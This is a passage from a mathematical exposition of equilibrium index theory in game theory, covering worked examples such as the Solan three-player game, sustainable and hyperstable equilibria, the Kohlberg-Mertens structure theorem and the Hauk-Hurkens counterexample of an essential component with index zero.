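The subgame explains why the Out component has index 0. Player 1 gets 3, 1 and 3/4 in the subgame's three equilibria. Out pays 2, so only the equilibrium that pays 3 remains when player 1 can choose Out, and it keeps its index because Out is strictly worse there. The indices must add up to +1 with or without the option, so the Out component's index is the sum of the other two equilibria's indices, +1 and −1. If Out paid player 1 only 0.9, it would eliminate only the mixed equilibrium, and the Out component would have index −1.

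### An equilibrium with a singular Jacobian

The three-player game of E. Solan and O. N. Solan has an isolated equilibrium whose index is harder to find. Choosing b always pays 0, and xᵢ is the amount by which player i's probability of a exceeds 1/2. Apart from a factor of 4, the players' payoffs from a are

p₁ = x₂ − x₃ + x₂x₃,

p₂ = x₃ − x₁ + x₃x₁,

p₃ = x₁ − x₂ + x₁x₂.

All three are zero when everyone mixes evenly. The rows of the Jacobian at that point are (0, 1, −1), (−1, 0, 1) and (1, −1, 0). Each row sums to zero, so the determinant is zero and has no sign.

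A zero determinant does not by itself make the index 0, just as x³ has zero slope at 0 but still changes sign there. Pahl settles the matter by algebra. Setting p₂ = 0 gives x₃ = x₁/(1 + x₁), and setting p₃ = 0 gives x₂ = x₁/(1 − x₁). Substituting both into p₁ leaves one expression in one unknown,

3x₁²/(1 − x₁²).

This is zero at x₁ = 0 and positive on both sides, so the index is 0.

Pahl's general method turns this observation into a count of dimensions. Take all power series in the free probabilities, measured from the equilibrium, and treat two series as equal if their difference is a combination of the equilibrium equations with power series as coefficients. The result is a vector space Q whose elements can also be multiplied. If Q has finite dimension, a formula that Eisenbud and Levine published in 1977 gives

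|index| = dim Q − 2 dim I.

Here I is a largest ideal in Q in which any two elements have product zero. An ideal is a subspace that contains the product of any of its elements with any element of Q. In the Solan game, the substitutions express x₂ and x₃ in terms of x₁, and the last equation gives x₁² = 0. Every element of Q then has the form α + βx₁, so Q has dimension 2. The multiples of x₁ form I, which has dimension 1, so the formula gives 2 − 2 · 1 = 0. For a single equation xᵐ = 0, the formula gives 0 if m is even and 1 if m is odd, which matches the fact that the graph of xᵐ crosses the horizontal axis only when m is odd.

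This method has the advantage of needing no perturbation. With perturbations, one has to know how small they must be and find every equilibrium that appears nearby. The Solan game is simple enough to check this way too. A slight increase in every player's payoff from a leaves no equilibrium near the even mixture. A decrease of 4θ, for small θ > 0, leaves two, one with x₁ = x₂ = x₃ = √θ and the other with x₁ = x₂ = x₃ = −√θ. At such a point with common value x, the Jacobian of (p₁, p₂, p₃) has determinant 2x(x² + 3), so the two equilibria have opposite indices.

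The sum rule gives a third check. The profile in which everyone chooses a is strict and has index +1, so the even mixture has index 0 if the game has no other equilibria. Pahl warns that ruling out others is not straightforward in general, but here the elimination above excludes any other completely mixed equilibrium. That leaves equilibria in which some player chooses a or b for certain, and by symmetry we can take that player to be player 1. If player 1 chooses a, player 3 earns 1 or 3 from a, depending on player 2's choice, and so must choose a; player 2 then prefers a as well. If player 1 chooses b, player 2 must choose a and player 3 must choose b, but then player 1 would do better with a, earning 3.

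### Which integers can be an index

Regular equilibria have index +1 or −1, but components can have any index, even in two-player games. This result appears in *Symmetry and p-stability* (Govindan, von Schemde and von Stengel, 2004), and von Schemde gives explicit examples. The construction uses an outside option to absorb chosen equilibria, as Out does in the entry game.

A component can also have a negative index. Suppose both players in a coordination game with m ≥ 2 strategies earn 10 if they match and 0 otherwise, and player 2 also has an outside option that pays 9 to player 2 and 0 to player 1 whatever player 1 does. The m strict equilibria survive, each with index +1. Every mixed equilibrium of the original game pays player 2 at most 5, so player 2 would now deviate to the outside option. The only other component is the one where player 2 takes the outside option, and its index must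 be 1 − m because the indices of all components sum to +1.

Positive values require an outside option that leaves only equilibria of index −1. The following game makes this possible:

| | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **1** | 13, 13 | 7, 12 | 1, 14 |
| **2** | 12, 7 | 8, 8 | 2, 1 |
| **3** | 14, 1 | 1, 2 | 1, 1 |

The game has three equilibria. In the first, both players mix strategies 1 and 2 evenly and earn 10, and the index is −1. In the second, both choose strategy 2 and earn 8, and the index is +1. In the third, both play strategies 1, 2 and 3 with probabilities 1/2, 1/12 and 5/12 and earn 7.5, and the index is +1. Adding an outside option that gives player 2 a payoff of 9 leaves only the first of these equilibria. Since the indices must sum to +1, the outside option's component has index 2. Placing k copies of the payoff table along the diagonal of a larger one, with zeros elsewhere,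 leaves k equilibria of index −1 and gives the outside option's component index k + 1.

These large indices belong to components with many points. An isolated, completely mixed equilibrium of a two-player game can only have index +1 or −1, because each player's payoff differences are linear in the other's probabilities. If the Jacobian were singular, the equations would have a line of solutions through the equilibrium, so it would not be isolated.

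With three players the equations contain products of probabilities, and Pahl proved in 2026 that every integer is the index of some isolated, completely mixed equilibrium. The proof begins with a map of the plane, such as (x, y) ↦ (x² − y², 2xy), which is z ↦ z² in complex numbers. As z goes once round 0, z² goes round it twice, so the zero at the origin has index 2. Other powers of z give the other positive integers, powers of the complex conjugate give the negative ones, and (x², y) gives 0. Pahl then uses a 2003 theorem of Datta to turn the polynomial equations for the map's zeros into the indifference conditions of a three-player game. Expected payoffs never contain the square of a single probability, so the construction introduces a second probability that must equal the first and multiplies the two. Pahl checks that this construction preserves the index.

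An index other than −1, 0 or +1 is possible only if the Jacobian's rank drops by at least two. If it drops by only one, the equations reduce to a single equation in one unknown, as in the Solan game. This is always the case for isolated, completely mixed equilibria when three players have two strategies each. Pahl also describes a game with two, three and three strategies in which the single equation has a triple root, so the Jacobian is singular but the index is not zero.

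### Index +1 and sustainable equilibria

For isolated equilibria, index +1 can be characterized without topology. In 1996 Myerson asked which equilibria could become a norm in a society where people have seen the game played many times, and suggested that the index might answer this. Hofbauer later called an equilibrium sustainable if adding or deleting strategies that are inferior replies to it can make it the game's only equilibrium. In *On Sustainable Equilibria*, Govindan, Laraki and Pahl (2020) proved that a regular equilibrium of any finite game is sustainable exactly when its index is +1, which von Schemde and von Stengel had shown for two players. One direction follows from the rules above, since a game's only equilibrium has index +1 and inferior replies do not affect the index. For the other direction, Govindan and colleagues change Nash's map away from the equilibrium to remove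 all other fixed points, which is possible because the indices of those points add up to 0. They then design new strategies that reproduce the effect.

Their construction for a battle-of-the-sexes game also works, with slightly different payoffs, for the subgame of the entry game. Add a strategy x for player 1 and y for player 2:

| | ℓ | r | y |
|---|---|---|---|
| **L** | 3, 1 | 0, 0 | 0, 1/2 |
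| **R** | 0, 0 | 1, 3 | −2, 4 |
| **x** | 1, 0 | 4, −2 | −1, −1 |

Now x strictly dominates R, and y strictly dominates r. Once R and r are eliminated, L strictly dominates x and ℓ strictly dominates y, so (L, ℓ) is the only equilibrium. Adding strategies in this way cannot make the mixed equilibrium, whose index is −1, the only equilibrium.

A sustainable equilibrium can still be unstable. McLennan argues that only equilibria of index +1 should be observed in practice, because those of index −1 are unstable whenever players adjust their strategies in directions that raise their payoffs. But the even mixture of all three strategies in the coordination game has index +1 and is unstable too. In the published version, *On sustainable equilibria* (2023), Govindan and colleagues note that sustainability also violates Mertens's decomposition axiom, which concerns unrelated games played side by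 side. Suppose two separate pairs of players each play the subgame of the entry game. The Jacobian of the combined game splits into two blocks, so its determinant at the profile where everyone mixes is (−16)(−16), which is positive. That profile has index +1 and is sustainable, although the mixed equilibrium of each subgame on its own is not. To avoid this, Govindan and colleagues propose a stricter concept, strongly sustainable equilibrium, and prove that every game with only regular equilibria has one.

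## Hyperstable sets and why every finite game has one

In 1986 Kohlberg and Mertens asked for sets of equilibria that are essential in every equivalent game. Their existence is not obvious, because an equivalent game can have any number of duplicates, and a single duplicate was enough to make {T, B} fail in the one-player game. Kohlberg and Mertens proved that such sets exist using a theorem about the shape of the set of all games together with their equilibria. Existence can also be proved with the index, which their proof does not use.

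### The structure theorem

Fix the players and their pure strategies, and let Γ be the space of all payoff tables. The graph of equilibria, E, is the set of all pairs (u, σ) in which σ is an equilibrium of the game u. The projection p sends each pair (u, σ) to u, so the pairs that p sends to a given game correspond to its equilibria.

A homeomorphism is a one-to-one correspondence that is continuous in both directions. The structure theorem has two parts:

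1. E is homeomorphic to Γ.
2. There is a continuous deformation of p into a homeomorphism during which only a bounded part of E ever enters any given bounded region of Γ.

E is therefore homeomorphic to a Euclidean space, however many folds it has above Γ. The condition about bounded regions is needed because any two continuous maps into Γ can be deformed into each other if points may come in from arbitrarily far away.

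The proof begins by splitting each payoff into two parts. Let aᵢ(sᵢ) be the average of uᵢ(sᵢ, s₋ᵢ) over all pure profiles s₋ᵢ of the other players, and let ũᵢ(s) = uᵢ(s) − aᵢ(sᵢ) be the remainder. In the entry game, player 1's averages are 2 for Out, 3/2 for L and 1/2 for R, and the remainders in row L are 3/2 and −3/2. A table u and a pair (ũ, a) contain the same information. Raising aᵢ(sᵢ) gives player i a bonus for using sᵢ.

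Now take an equilibrium σ of u and add each strategy's probability to its payoff:

zᵢ(sᵢ) = σᵢ(sᵢ) + uᵢ(sᵢ, σ₋ᵢ).

The homeomorphism sends (u, σ) to (ũ, z), the game in Γ with the same remainders as u and with z as its averages. We have to show that (ũ, z) determines both σ and u.

*Fast Algorithms for Rank-1 Bimatrix Games* (2018) contains a helpful picture of this step for two players. Think of the numbers zᵢ(sᵢ) as the heights of poles standing in water. There is exactly one water level wᵢ at which the parts above the surface have a total length of 1, and these parts are the probabilities:

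σᵢ(sᵢ) = max(zᵢ(sᵢ) − wᵢ, 0).

For heights of 3.7, 3.1 and 2, the water level is 2.9. The probabilities are 0.8, 0.2 and 0, and subtracting them from the heights leaves payoffs of 2.9, 2.9 and 2. The method works because in an equilibrium all the strategies a player uses earn the same payoff, wᵢ, and no other strategy earns more. The resulting profile is also the nearest one to z, which is the r(z) that Govindan and Wilson use to define the index.

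With σ known, the averages follow from

aᵢ(sᵢ) = zᵢ(sᵢ) − σᵢ(sᵢ) − ũᵢ(sᵢ, σ₋ᵢ),

and ũ and a together give u. We can start from any (ũ, z) at all. In the resulting game every strategy in use earns wᵢ and every other strategy earns at most wᵢ, so σ is an equilibrium. Each step is continuous, which completes the first part of the theorem.

For the second part, label each point of E by its (ũ, z). The projection then sends (ũ, z) to (ũ, a), and the deformation moves in a straight line between the two:

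pₜ(ũ, z) = (ũ, (1 − t)z + ta), for t from 0 to 1.

At t = 0 this is the homeomorphism, and at t = 1 it is the projection. The remainders do not change with t. If K is the largest absolute value in ũ, then z and a differ by at most 1 + K in each entry, so the set of points mapped into any bounded region is itself bounded.

### The one-player game

In the game with one player and two strategies, T and B, there are no opponents to average over, so the averages equal the payoffs and the remainders are zero. Let d be the payoff from T minus the payoff from B, and let x be the probability of T. The graph has three pieces: x = 0 where d is negative, a vertical segment from x = 0 to x = 1 at d = 0, and x = 1 where d is positive.

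Let e be the difference between the two entries of z, which is e = d + 2x − 1. On the first piece e rises to −1, on the segment it goes from −1 to 1, and on the last piece it continues upwards from 1. Each real number e occurs exactly once, so measuring position by e straightens the graph into a line. In terms of e, the projection is

- d = e + 1 if e < −1,
- d = 0 if −1 ≤ e ≤ 1,
- d = e − 1 if e > 1.

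The deformation (1 − t)e + td has slope 1 − t in the middle and slope 1 elsewhere. It is a homeomorphism for every t below 1. At t = 1 the middle becomes flat, so a whole segment of equilibria lies over a single game.

With more players the projection can also fold back, as in von Schemde's Z. The projection deforms into a homeomorphism, which covers each game once, so the folds must cancel when we count them with signs. This also shows why the indices of a game's equilibrium components add up to +1.

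The corners at e = −1 and e = 1 show that the graph is not smooth. Solan and Solan (2019), in *Logit Equilibrium as an Approximation of Nash Equilibrium*, approximated it uniformly by the smooth graph of logit equilibria, in which players choose better strategies with higher probability but never with certainty. De Michelis and Germano (2000), in *On knots and dynamics in games*, proved that the graph is unknotted, so one can straighten it within the surrounding space of games and profiles. Slices and projections of the graph can be much more complicated. Levy, in *Slicing the Nash equilibrium manifold*, showed that if a function is defined by polynomial inequalities and depends on a parameter, its fixed points, followed as the parameter varies, are a projection of the equilibria of some family of games.

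### From the graph to a robust component

Let C₁, …, Cₖ be the components of a game u. Kohlberg and Mertens prove that at least one of them is essential by supposing that none is and then deforming the projection until it misses u:

1. Surround the components with disjoint neighbourhoods V₁, …, Vₖ, small enough that for each j some games arbitrarily close to u have no equilibrium in Vⱼ. Choose a ball D of games around u so small that every equilibrium of every game in D lies in one of these neighbourhoods. The part of E above D then splits into k separate pieces, one for each neighbourhood.
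2. For each j, pick a game vⱼ in the interior of D that has no equilibrium in Vⱼ. The projection of the j-th piece misses vⱼ.
3. Push the projection of the j-th piece straight outwards from vⱼ to the boundary of D. Points already on the boundary stay where they are, so the pieces still fit the rest of the graph. After all k pushes, no pair projects to the interior of D, and in particular none projects to u.
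4. The new projection differs from the old one only above D, so on a large enough sphere it still deforms into the identity (once we identify E with Γ) without passing through u. Pushing all its values outwards from u to that sphere would give a continuous map from a solid ball to its surface that deforms into the identity on the surface. No such map exists, by Brouwer's theorem.

Kinoshita's theorem about continuous maps already gives this result for a single table. The argument above stays within the space of games, and the pushes in step 3 can use a different game vⱼ for each component, so it is enough that each component fails for *some* small payoff perturbation.

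We must also account for equivalent games, which can contain duplicate strategies. Replacing each duplicate with the mixture it copies turns any profile of the game with duplicates into a profile of the original game. The profiles that map to a given σ form a convex set, so the equilibrium components of the two games match one to one, and we can give matching components the same label.

Adding duplicate strategies can make an essential component inessential, but it cannot make an inessential component essential. Suppose a small payoff perturbation of the original game leaves no equilibrium near some component. Giving each duplicate the perturbed payoffs of the mixture it copies produces a small perturbation of the larger game, which then has no equilibrium near the corresponding component.

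Suppose that each of the k components is not essential in some equivalent game. We can then build a single equivalent game that contains all the duplicates from these k games, and none of the components is essential in it. This is a contradiction, because every finite game has an essential component. At least one component is therefore essential in every equivalent game, which is Kohlberg and Mertens's Proposition 1.

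In the entry game, the Out component is not essential in the original table, so (L, ℓ) must be the component that remains essential under every addition of duplicates. We can conclude this without examining any larger table.

The same reasoning applies to other families of games that have a structure theorem. The map (u, σ) ↦ (ũ, z) does not keep zero-sum games zero-sum, but *Fast Algorithms for Rank-1 Bimatrix Games* contains a two-player variant that leaves the sum of the players' payoffs in each cell unchanged, so some component survives all small perturbations that preserve these sums. For games with a fixed tree, *Structure theorems for game trees* (Govindan and Wilson, 2002) gives a counterexample to the corresponding theorem for equilibrium outcomes when only the payoffs at the endpoints vary. It also proves a version of the theorem in which perturbed strategies give every path through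 the tree a positive probability.

### Hyperstable sets

Let S be a closed set of equilibria of u. For each game ū equivalent to u, let S̄ be the set of profiles of ū equivalent to those in S. S satisfies the robustness condition if, for every such ū and every ε > 0, there is a δ > 0 such that every game within δ of ū has an equilibrium within ε of S̄.

Kohlberg and Mertens call S hyperstable if it satisfies this condition and no smaller closed set of equilibria does. Pahl and Pimienta, like most later authors, drop minimality and call a component hyperstable if it satisfies the condition. In both versions δ may depend on the equivalent game. Uniform hyperstability is stricter and requires the same δ for every equivalent game.

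By Proposition 1, some component satisfies the condition, and Zorn's lemma gives a minimal closed subset of it that also does. A chain is a collection of sets in which, of any two, one contains the other. By the lemma, a family of sets has a minimal member if, for every chain in the family, some member of the family is contained in every set of the chain. Here the family consists of all closed subsets of the component that satisfy the condition, and the natural candidate for such a member is the intersection S of the sets in the chain.

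The intersection S is closed, and it is nonempty because the set of mixed profiles is compact. To check the condition, let ū be an equivalent game and let ε > 0. Some set S′ in the chain has all of S̄′ within ε/2 of S̄. Otherwise, the points of these sets at least ε/2 from S̄ would form a chain of nonempty compact sets, and a point in their intersection would belong to S̄ while lying at least ε/2 from S̄, which is impossible. Since S′ satisfies the condition, there is a δ > 0 such that every game within δ of ū has an equilibrium within ε/2 of S̄′, and therefore within ε of S̄. So S satisfies the condition, and the lemma gives a hyperstable set inside a single component.

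The same argument applies to any definition that requires a minimal closed set with an equilibrium near it after every sufficiently small perturbation of a given kind, provided that at least one closed set meets this condition. A minimal set need not be unique. In a coordination game, for example, each strict equilibrium is a hyperstable set by itself.

### A game whose only hyperstable set is a circle

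Minimality does not guarantee a small set. Kohlberg and Mertens gave the following example:

| | L | R | M |
|---|---|---|---|
| **t** | 1, 1 | −1, 1 | 0, −1 |
| **b** | 1, −1 | −2, −2 | 0, −1 |
| **m** | −1, 0 | −1, 0 | 0, 0 |

The six pure equilibria are, in cyclic order, (t, L), (t, R), (m, R), (m, M), (b, M) and (b, L). Each differs from the next in only one player's strategy, and that player is indifferent between the two strategies, so any mixture of them also gives an equilibrium. These mixtures form six line segments that join into a closed loop, and there are no other equilibria.

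The whole loop satisfies the robustness condition because it contains every equilibrium of the game. No smaller closed set satisfies it. The game is the same for both players if we match t with L, m with M and b with R, so we need only consider the three sides of the loop on which player 2's strategy is fixed. If a closed set leaves out a point where player 1 plays some mixture X of two rows, we add X as a row of its own, unless it already is one, and perturb the payoffs by a small ε > 0 as follows.

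- **Player 2 plays L, and X mixes t and b.** Add ε to player 2's payoffs throughout column L and to player 1's payoff at (X, L). Then L strictly dominates M and R, and X is the only best reply to L.
- **Player 2 plays R, and X mixes t and m.** Subtract ε from player 1's payoffs in row b, and add ε to player 2's payoffs in column R and to player 1's payoff at (X, R). Then t strictly dominates b. Without b, R strictly dominates L and M, and X is the only best reply to R.
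- **Player 2 plays M, and X mixes m and b.** Add ε to player 1's payoffs at (b, L) and (X, M), and to player 2's payoffs at (t, L), (m, M), (b, M) and (X, M). A mixture of L with a little M now strictly dominates R. Without R, a mixture of b with a little X strictly dominates t (if X is b, then b alone does). After that M strictly dominates L, and X is the only best reply to M.

In each case the perturbed game's only equilibrium is equivalent to the missing point. Since ε can be as small as we like with the same extra row, the set that omits this point is not robust, and the only hyperstable set is the entire circle.

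Govindan, Laraki and Pahl (2023), in *O'Neill's Theorem for Games*, reach one of these points in a different way. They add a copy L′ of column L and perturb the payoffs so that player 1 prefers t against L and b against L′, while player 2 prefers L′ against t and L against b. The other strategies are strictly dominated, and the remaining game resembles matching pennies. Its only equilibrium is equivalent to player 1 mixing t and b evenly and player 2 playing L, and it has index +1. Reversing player 2's two preferences turns the remaining game into a coordination game. The same mixture is still an equilibrium, but its index is now −1, and the game also has two strict equilibria with index +1.

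Suppose we choose finitely many completely mixed profiles close to any component of index c, and give each a sign, +1 or −1, so that the signs add up to c. Some equivalent game then has an arbitrarily small payoff perturbation whose equilibria near the component correspond exactly to the chosen profiles, with the chosen signs as their indices. O'Neill had earlier proved the same kind of result for continuous maps. So no equilibrium in a component of nonzero index is more robust than the others, because a perturbation can leave equilibria only near any chosen point of the component.

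This theorem allows the number of duplicates to grow as the perturbation shrinks, whereas hyperstability fixes the equivalent game first, so the theorem does not by itself prove that every hyperstable set is a whole component. For two-player trees with generic payoffs, however, Pahl and Pimienta show that a closed, connected set that is robust in every equivalent game must be a whole component. In such games the two definitions of hyperstability differ little in practice.

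### What hyperstability guarantees

Pahl and Pimienta describe hyperstability as the first equilibrium concept to combine existence, sequential rationality, invariance and iterated dominance. Invariance, which means that equivalent games have equivalent solutions, follows directly from the definition. Sequential rationality holds because every hyperstable set contains a proper equilibrium, which induces a sequential equilibrium in any game tree with that normal form.

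Iterated dominance means that after we delete a weakly dominated strategy, the old solution S contains a solution of the smaller game. Suppose that a mixture τᵢ weakly dominates sᵢ, and consider any small payoff perturbation of the game without sᵢ. We extend it to the full game by changing player i's payoffs from sᵢ by the same amounts as those from τᵢ, then subtracting a small ε. This makes τᵢ strictly dominate sᵢ, so no equilibrium of the full perturbed game uses sᵢ, and all its equilibria are also equilibria of the smaller perturbed game. At least one of them is close to S. As the perturbations shrink, these nearby equilibria can accumulate only at points of S that do not use sᵢ, so those points form a robust set in the smaller game. Duplicates do not affect the argument, and Zorn's lemma gives a minimal robust set within this one.

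We can also delete any strategy that is strictly worse than a best reply at every equilibrium in S. After a small enough perturbation, the equilibria close to S still do not use that strategy, so S remains robust without it.

These two properties turn Hillas and Kohlberg's informal case against Out into a proof. Suppose the Out component of the entry game were hyperstable. R is strictly worse than Out throughout the component, so the component would still be robust after we delete R. In the smaller game, ℓ weakly dominates r, because player 2 is indifferent if player 1 plays Out and prefers ℓ if player 1 plays L. After we delete r, the game would still need an equilibrium in which player 1 plays Out. But against ℓ, player 1 earns 3 from L and only 2 from Out, so no such equilibrium exists.

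### The failure of admissibility

A hyperstable set always contains an admissible equilibrium, since every closed essential set contains a perfect one. It may also contain equilibria that are not admissible, as in the circle game. In that game, t weakly dominates both m and b, and L weakly dominates both M and R. The only admissible equilibrium is (t, L), which gives each player 1, the highest payoff in the table. Yet the hyperstable set includes (m, M), where both players use weakly dominated strategies and earn 0.

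This happens even without duplicates. If X is row m, the third perturbation above leaves (m, M) as the only equilibrium without adding anything to the table. Every essential set must therefore contain (m, M), and a set without the inadmissible equilibria would not be robust.

Whether this counts against hyperstability depends on what the perturbations represent. Against M, rows t and m both give a payoff of exactly 0. If the payoffs are only approximate, m may actually be the better reply to M, so there is no reason to exclude it. If the payoffs are exact and the players worry only about mistakes, there is no reason to play m, because t does better whenever L has positive probability and equally well otherwise.

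In trees with generic payoffs, the problem does not affect the predicted outcome. Pahl and Pimienta note that every hyperstable outcome there also comes from a Mertens-stable set, which contains only admissible equilibria. For arbitrary tables, Kohlberg and Mertens used a smaller class of perturbations, in which players choose every pure strategy by mistake with some small probability. These mistakes make t strictly better than m and b, and L strictly better than M and R, so (t, L) is the only equilibrium of every perturbed game and is robust as a single point.

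## What a nonzero index guarantees, and where the converse fails

Kohlberg and Mertens proved that some component is essential in every equivalent game, but their proof does not show which one. The index can often be used to find such a component, because every component with a nonzero index has this property. A component of index 0 can still be essential, however, and whether the converse holds for completely mixed equilibria is only partly settled.

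### O'Neill's theorem

Barrett O'Neill proved in *Essential Sets and Fixed Points* (1953) that a component of fixed points is topologically essential exactly when its index is nonzero. For a single fixed point of a map f, the index counts how many times the displacement x − f(x) wraps around the origin as x ranges over the surface of a small ball around the fixed point.

Suppose first that the index is not zero. A close enough map has nearly the same arrows on the surface, so its arrows wrap the same nonzero number of times. If that map had no fixed point in the ball, we could shrink the surface to a point without meeting an arrow of length zero, and the count would stay the same. But on a tiny sphere around a point with a nonzero arrow, all the arrows point in almost the same direction, so the count there is 0. The new map must therefore have a fixed point in the ball.

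Now suppose the index is 0, and choose the ball so small that all its arrows are shorter than ε. By a theorem of Heinz Hopf, arrows that wrap zero times around the sphere can be continued into the ball without any vanishing. Shorten any new arrow longer than ε. The map with these arrows is within 2ε of f and has no fixed point in the ball.

### Nonzero index implies essential

Topologically essential components are also essential in the game, so every component of equilibria with a nonzero index is essential. Govindan and Wilson credit this result to Klaus Ritzberger (1994). Their own proof also shows how small the payoff changes have to be:

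1. Surround the component C with a closed neighbourhood U that contains no other equilibria and has none on its boundary. At every boundary profile, some player can gain by deviating. Let γ be the smallest value on the boundary of the largest such gain. It is positive because the boundary is compact.
2. Change every payoff by less than γ/2. Every expected payoff then changes by less than γ/2, so a deviation that gained at least γ is still profitable. No boundary profile has become an equilibrium.
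3. The same is true of every game on the straight line between the old payoff table and the new one. No equilibrium crosses the boundary along the way, so the indices inside U still add up to the index of C.
4. If that index is not zero, the new game has an equilibrium in U.

We can choose U as small as we like, so C is essential. After a generic perturbation, every equilibrium has index +1 or −1, so a component of index c has at least |c| equilibria nearby. If c is positive, at least c of them have index +1. If c is negative, Govindan and colleagues show that some generic perturbations of equivalent games leave only equilibria of index −1 near the component.

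Duplicates do not affect the bound γ/2. In a game with duplicates, every profile on the boundary of the corresponding neighbourhood is equivalent to one on the boundary of U, so some player can still gain at least γ there. The index is also the same. The same bound on payoff changes therefore works for all equivalent games, which makes the component uniformly hyperstable. Govindan and Wilson call this property "hyperstable".

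### Existence from the index

The indices of a game's components add up to +1, so at least one component has a positive index. That component is essential, and it stays essential in every equivalent game because duplicate strategies do not change its index. This gives another proof that every finite game has a hyperstable component, without the structure theorem or the pushing argument of Kohlberg and Mertens.

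It can also identify robust components that would be hard to check directly. Hauk and Hurkens (1999), in *On Forward Induction and Evolutionary and Strategic Stability*, give an example in which player 1 can choose Out, which pays 3 to player 1 and 0 to player 2, or enter the following game:

| | L | C | R |
|---|---|---|---|
| **T** | 6, 6 | 2, 2 | 0, 7 |
| **M** | 2, 2 | 6, 6 | 0, 0 |
| **B** | 0, 0 | 7, 0 | 1, 1 |

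This subgame has three equilibria. In the first, both players mix their first two strategies evenly, player 1 earns 4, and the index is −1. In the second, both mix all three strategies evenly and player 1 earns 8/3. In the third, they play (B, R) and player 1 earns 1. The second and third each have index +1. Only the first pays player 1 more than Out, so the Out component has index +2 and is hyperstable.

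Van Damme had argued in 1989 that players should reject Out in games like this. If only one equilibrium of the subgame gives player 1 a higher payoff than Out, entering shows that player 1 expects that equilibrium, and player 2 should play accordingly. This is a form of forward induction, in which players draw conclusions from each other's earlier choices. The example shows that hyperstability can conflict with this reasoning.

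The equilibrium with payoff 4 can have index −1 because it is mixed. If the subgame equilibrium that player 1 prefers to Out is strict, its index is +1 and the Out component has index 0. Such games are a natural place to look for an essential component of index 0.

### Nearby maps that do not come from games

If a component has index 0, O'Neill's theorem gives maps arbitrarily close to Nash's map that have no fixed point near the component. Such a map need not be the Nash map of any game, because a game has only finitely many payoffs to change, while a continuous map can be changed differently at every point.

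The difference is clearer if we change payoffs only by adding bonuses for particular pure strategies. The displacement map g then sends each equilibrium of a game with bonuses to the list of those bonuses. So if g takes every small value near the component, every game with small bonuses has an equilibrium near the component. A nonzero index guarantees that g takes all these values, but some maps with index 0 also take them.

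For example, take the map of the plane that sends the point at distance r and angle θ from the origin to the point at distance r and angle 4 sin θ, measured in radians. As θ goes once round the circle, the new angle rises from 0 to 4, falls to −4 and returns to 0. The net turn is zero, so the zero at the origin has index 0. But the interval from −4 to 4 is longer than a full circle, so the map takes every value, and adding a constant cannot remove all its zeros. Removing them requires shifting different points in different directions.

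Govindan and Wilson conjectured that in games essential components always have nonzero index. *A sufficient condition for invariance of essential components* (Wilson and Govindan, 1996) had already shown that a component stays essential when duplicates are added if its degree, which equals its index, is nonzero. Pahl and Pimienta trace the conjecture to two papers from 1997. One of them, *Uniqueness of the index for Nash equilibria of two-player games* (Wilson and Govindan, 1997), proved that in two-player games the index does not depend on the map used to define it. Hauk and Hurkens circulated a counterexample to the conjecture in 1999 and published it in 2002.

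### The Hauk-Hurkens game

Player 1 again chooses between Out and a game with three strategies for each player:

| | L | C | R |
|---|---|---|---|
| **T** | 5, 4 | −15, 0 | −11, 2 |
| **M** | −23, 0 | −1, 8 | 3, 1 |
| **B** | −1, 2 | −21, −2 | 1, 3 |
| **Out** | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |

The subgame after entry has five equilibria. The strict equilibrium (T, L) gives player 1 a payoff of 5, and the other four give −1/3, −1, −7 and −25/3. If player 1 enters with positive probability in an equilibrium of the whole game, play after entry must be an equilibrium of the subgame that gives player 1 at least 0, and only (T, L) does.

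In all other equilibria player 1 plays Out for certain. Let l, c and r be the probabilities of L, C and R. Out is a best reply exactly when none of the other rows pays more than 0:

5l − 15c − 11r ≤ 0 (row T),

−23l − c + 3r ≤ 0 (row M),

−l − 21c + r ≤ 0 (row B).

These inequalities describe a hexagon in the triangle of player 2's mixed strategies. The Out equilibria therefore form a single component. Since (T, L) has index +1 and the indices add up to +1, the Out component has index 0.

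To test whether it is essential, we first change only player 2's payoffs in the Out row. Let x be player 2's new payoff from L minus that from C, and let y be the new payoff from R minus that from C. These changes break player 2's ties, but player 1 can restore some of the ties by entering with a small probability.

Suppose player 2 plays L with probability 3/4 and C with probability 1/4, which makes player 1 indifferent between T and Out. Let player 1 mix the two, with t times as much probability on T as on Out. Player 2's payoffs relative to C, divided by the probability of Out, are then 4t + x from L and 2t + y from R. L and C are equally good if t = −x/4, which requires x ≤ 0. R is then no better if 2y ≤ x. So when x ≤ 0 and 2y ≤ x, the perturbed game has an equilibrium close to the component. The same calculation at each corner of the hexagon gives the following table. The index listed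 there applies when the inequalities are strict.

| Corner | Player 2's strategy (L, C, R) | Player 1 mixes Out with | Condition | Index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P₁ | 3/4, 1/4, 0 | T | x ≤ 0 and 2y ≤ x | −1 |
| P₂ | 11/16, 0, 5/16 | T | y ≥ x and 2y ≥ x | −1 |
| P₃ | 1/2, 0, 1/2 | B | y ≤ x and 4y ≤ 5x | −1 |
| P₄ | 31/282, 10/282, 241/282 | M and B | 4y ≤ 5x and 8y ≤ 7x | +1 |
| P₅ | 0, 3/4, 1/4 | M | y ≥ 0 and 8y ≥ 7x | +1 |
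| P₆ | 0, 1, 0 | nothing | x ≤ 0 and y ≤ 0 | +1 |

The first three corners cover every case. If x ≥ 0, there is an equilibrium at P₂ when y ≥ x and at P₃ when y < x. If x < 0, there is one at P₂ when 2y ≥ x and at P₁ when 2y < x. Changing the other payoffs in the table moves the corners slightly and tilts some of the dividing lines. Every case is still covered, because P₁ and P₂ still share one dividing line, P₂ and P₃ share another, and the remaining conditions hold strictly. Every small payoff perturbation therefore leaves an equilibrium near the Out component, so the component is essential despite its index of 0. Even the three equilibria in which player 1 plays Out and player 2 plays P₁, P₂ or P₃ form an essential set.

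Each corner's condition describes a wedge in the plane of pairs (x, y), and neighbouring corners have wedges that share an edge. As we go round the hexagon from P₁ to P₃, the wedges turn clockwise through slightly more than a full circle. From P₄ to P₆ they turn back by the same amount. The angle 4 sin θ turns forward and back in a similar way as θ goes from 0 to 2π. The wedges' total turn is zero, but every direction lies in at least two of them, one with index −1 and one with index +1. After a generic perturbation, two or four equilibria remain nearby, and their indices sum to zero.

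In the entry game player 2 has only two strategies, so the Out row has only one payoff difference, which can only go up or down. A change in one direction leaves two equilibria of opposite index near the Out component, and a change in the other leaves none. With a third strategy the differences form a plane, and the wedges can go all the way round and back.

A single duplicate makes the component fail. Let z be the mixture that plays L with probability 61/81 and C with probability 20/81. Hauk and Hurkens give z its own column and raise player 2's payoff at (Out, z) by ε > 0. No equilibrium of the new game uses Out, for the following reasons:

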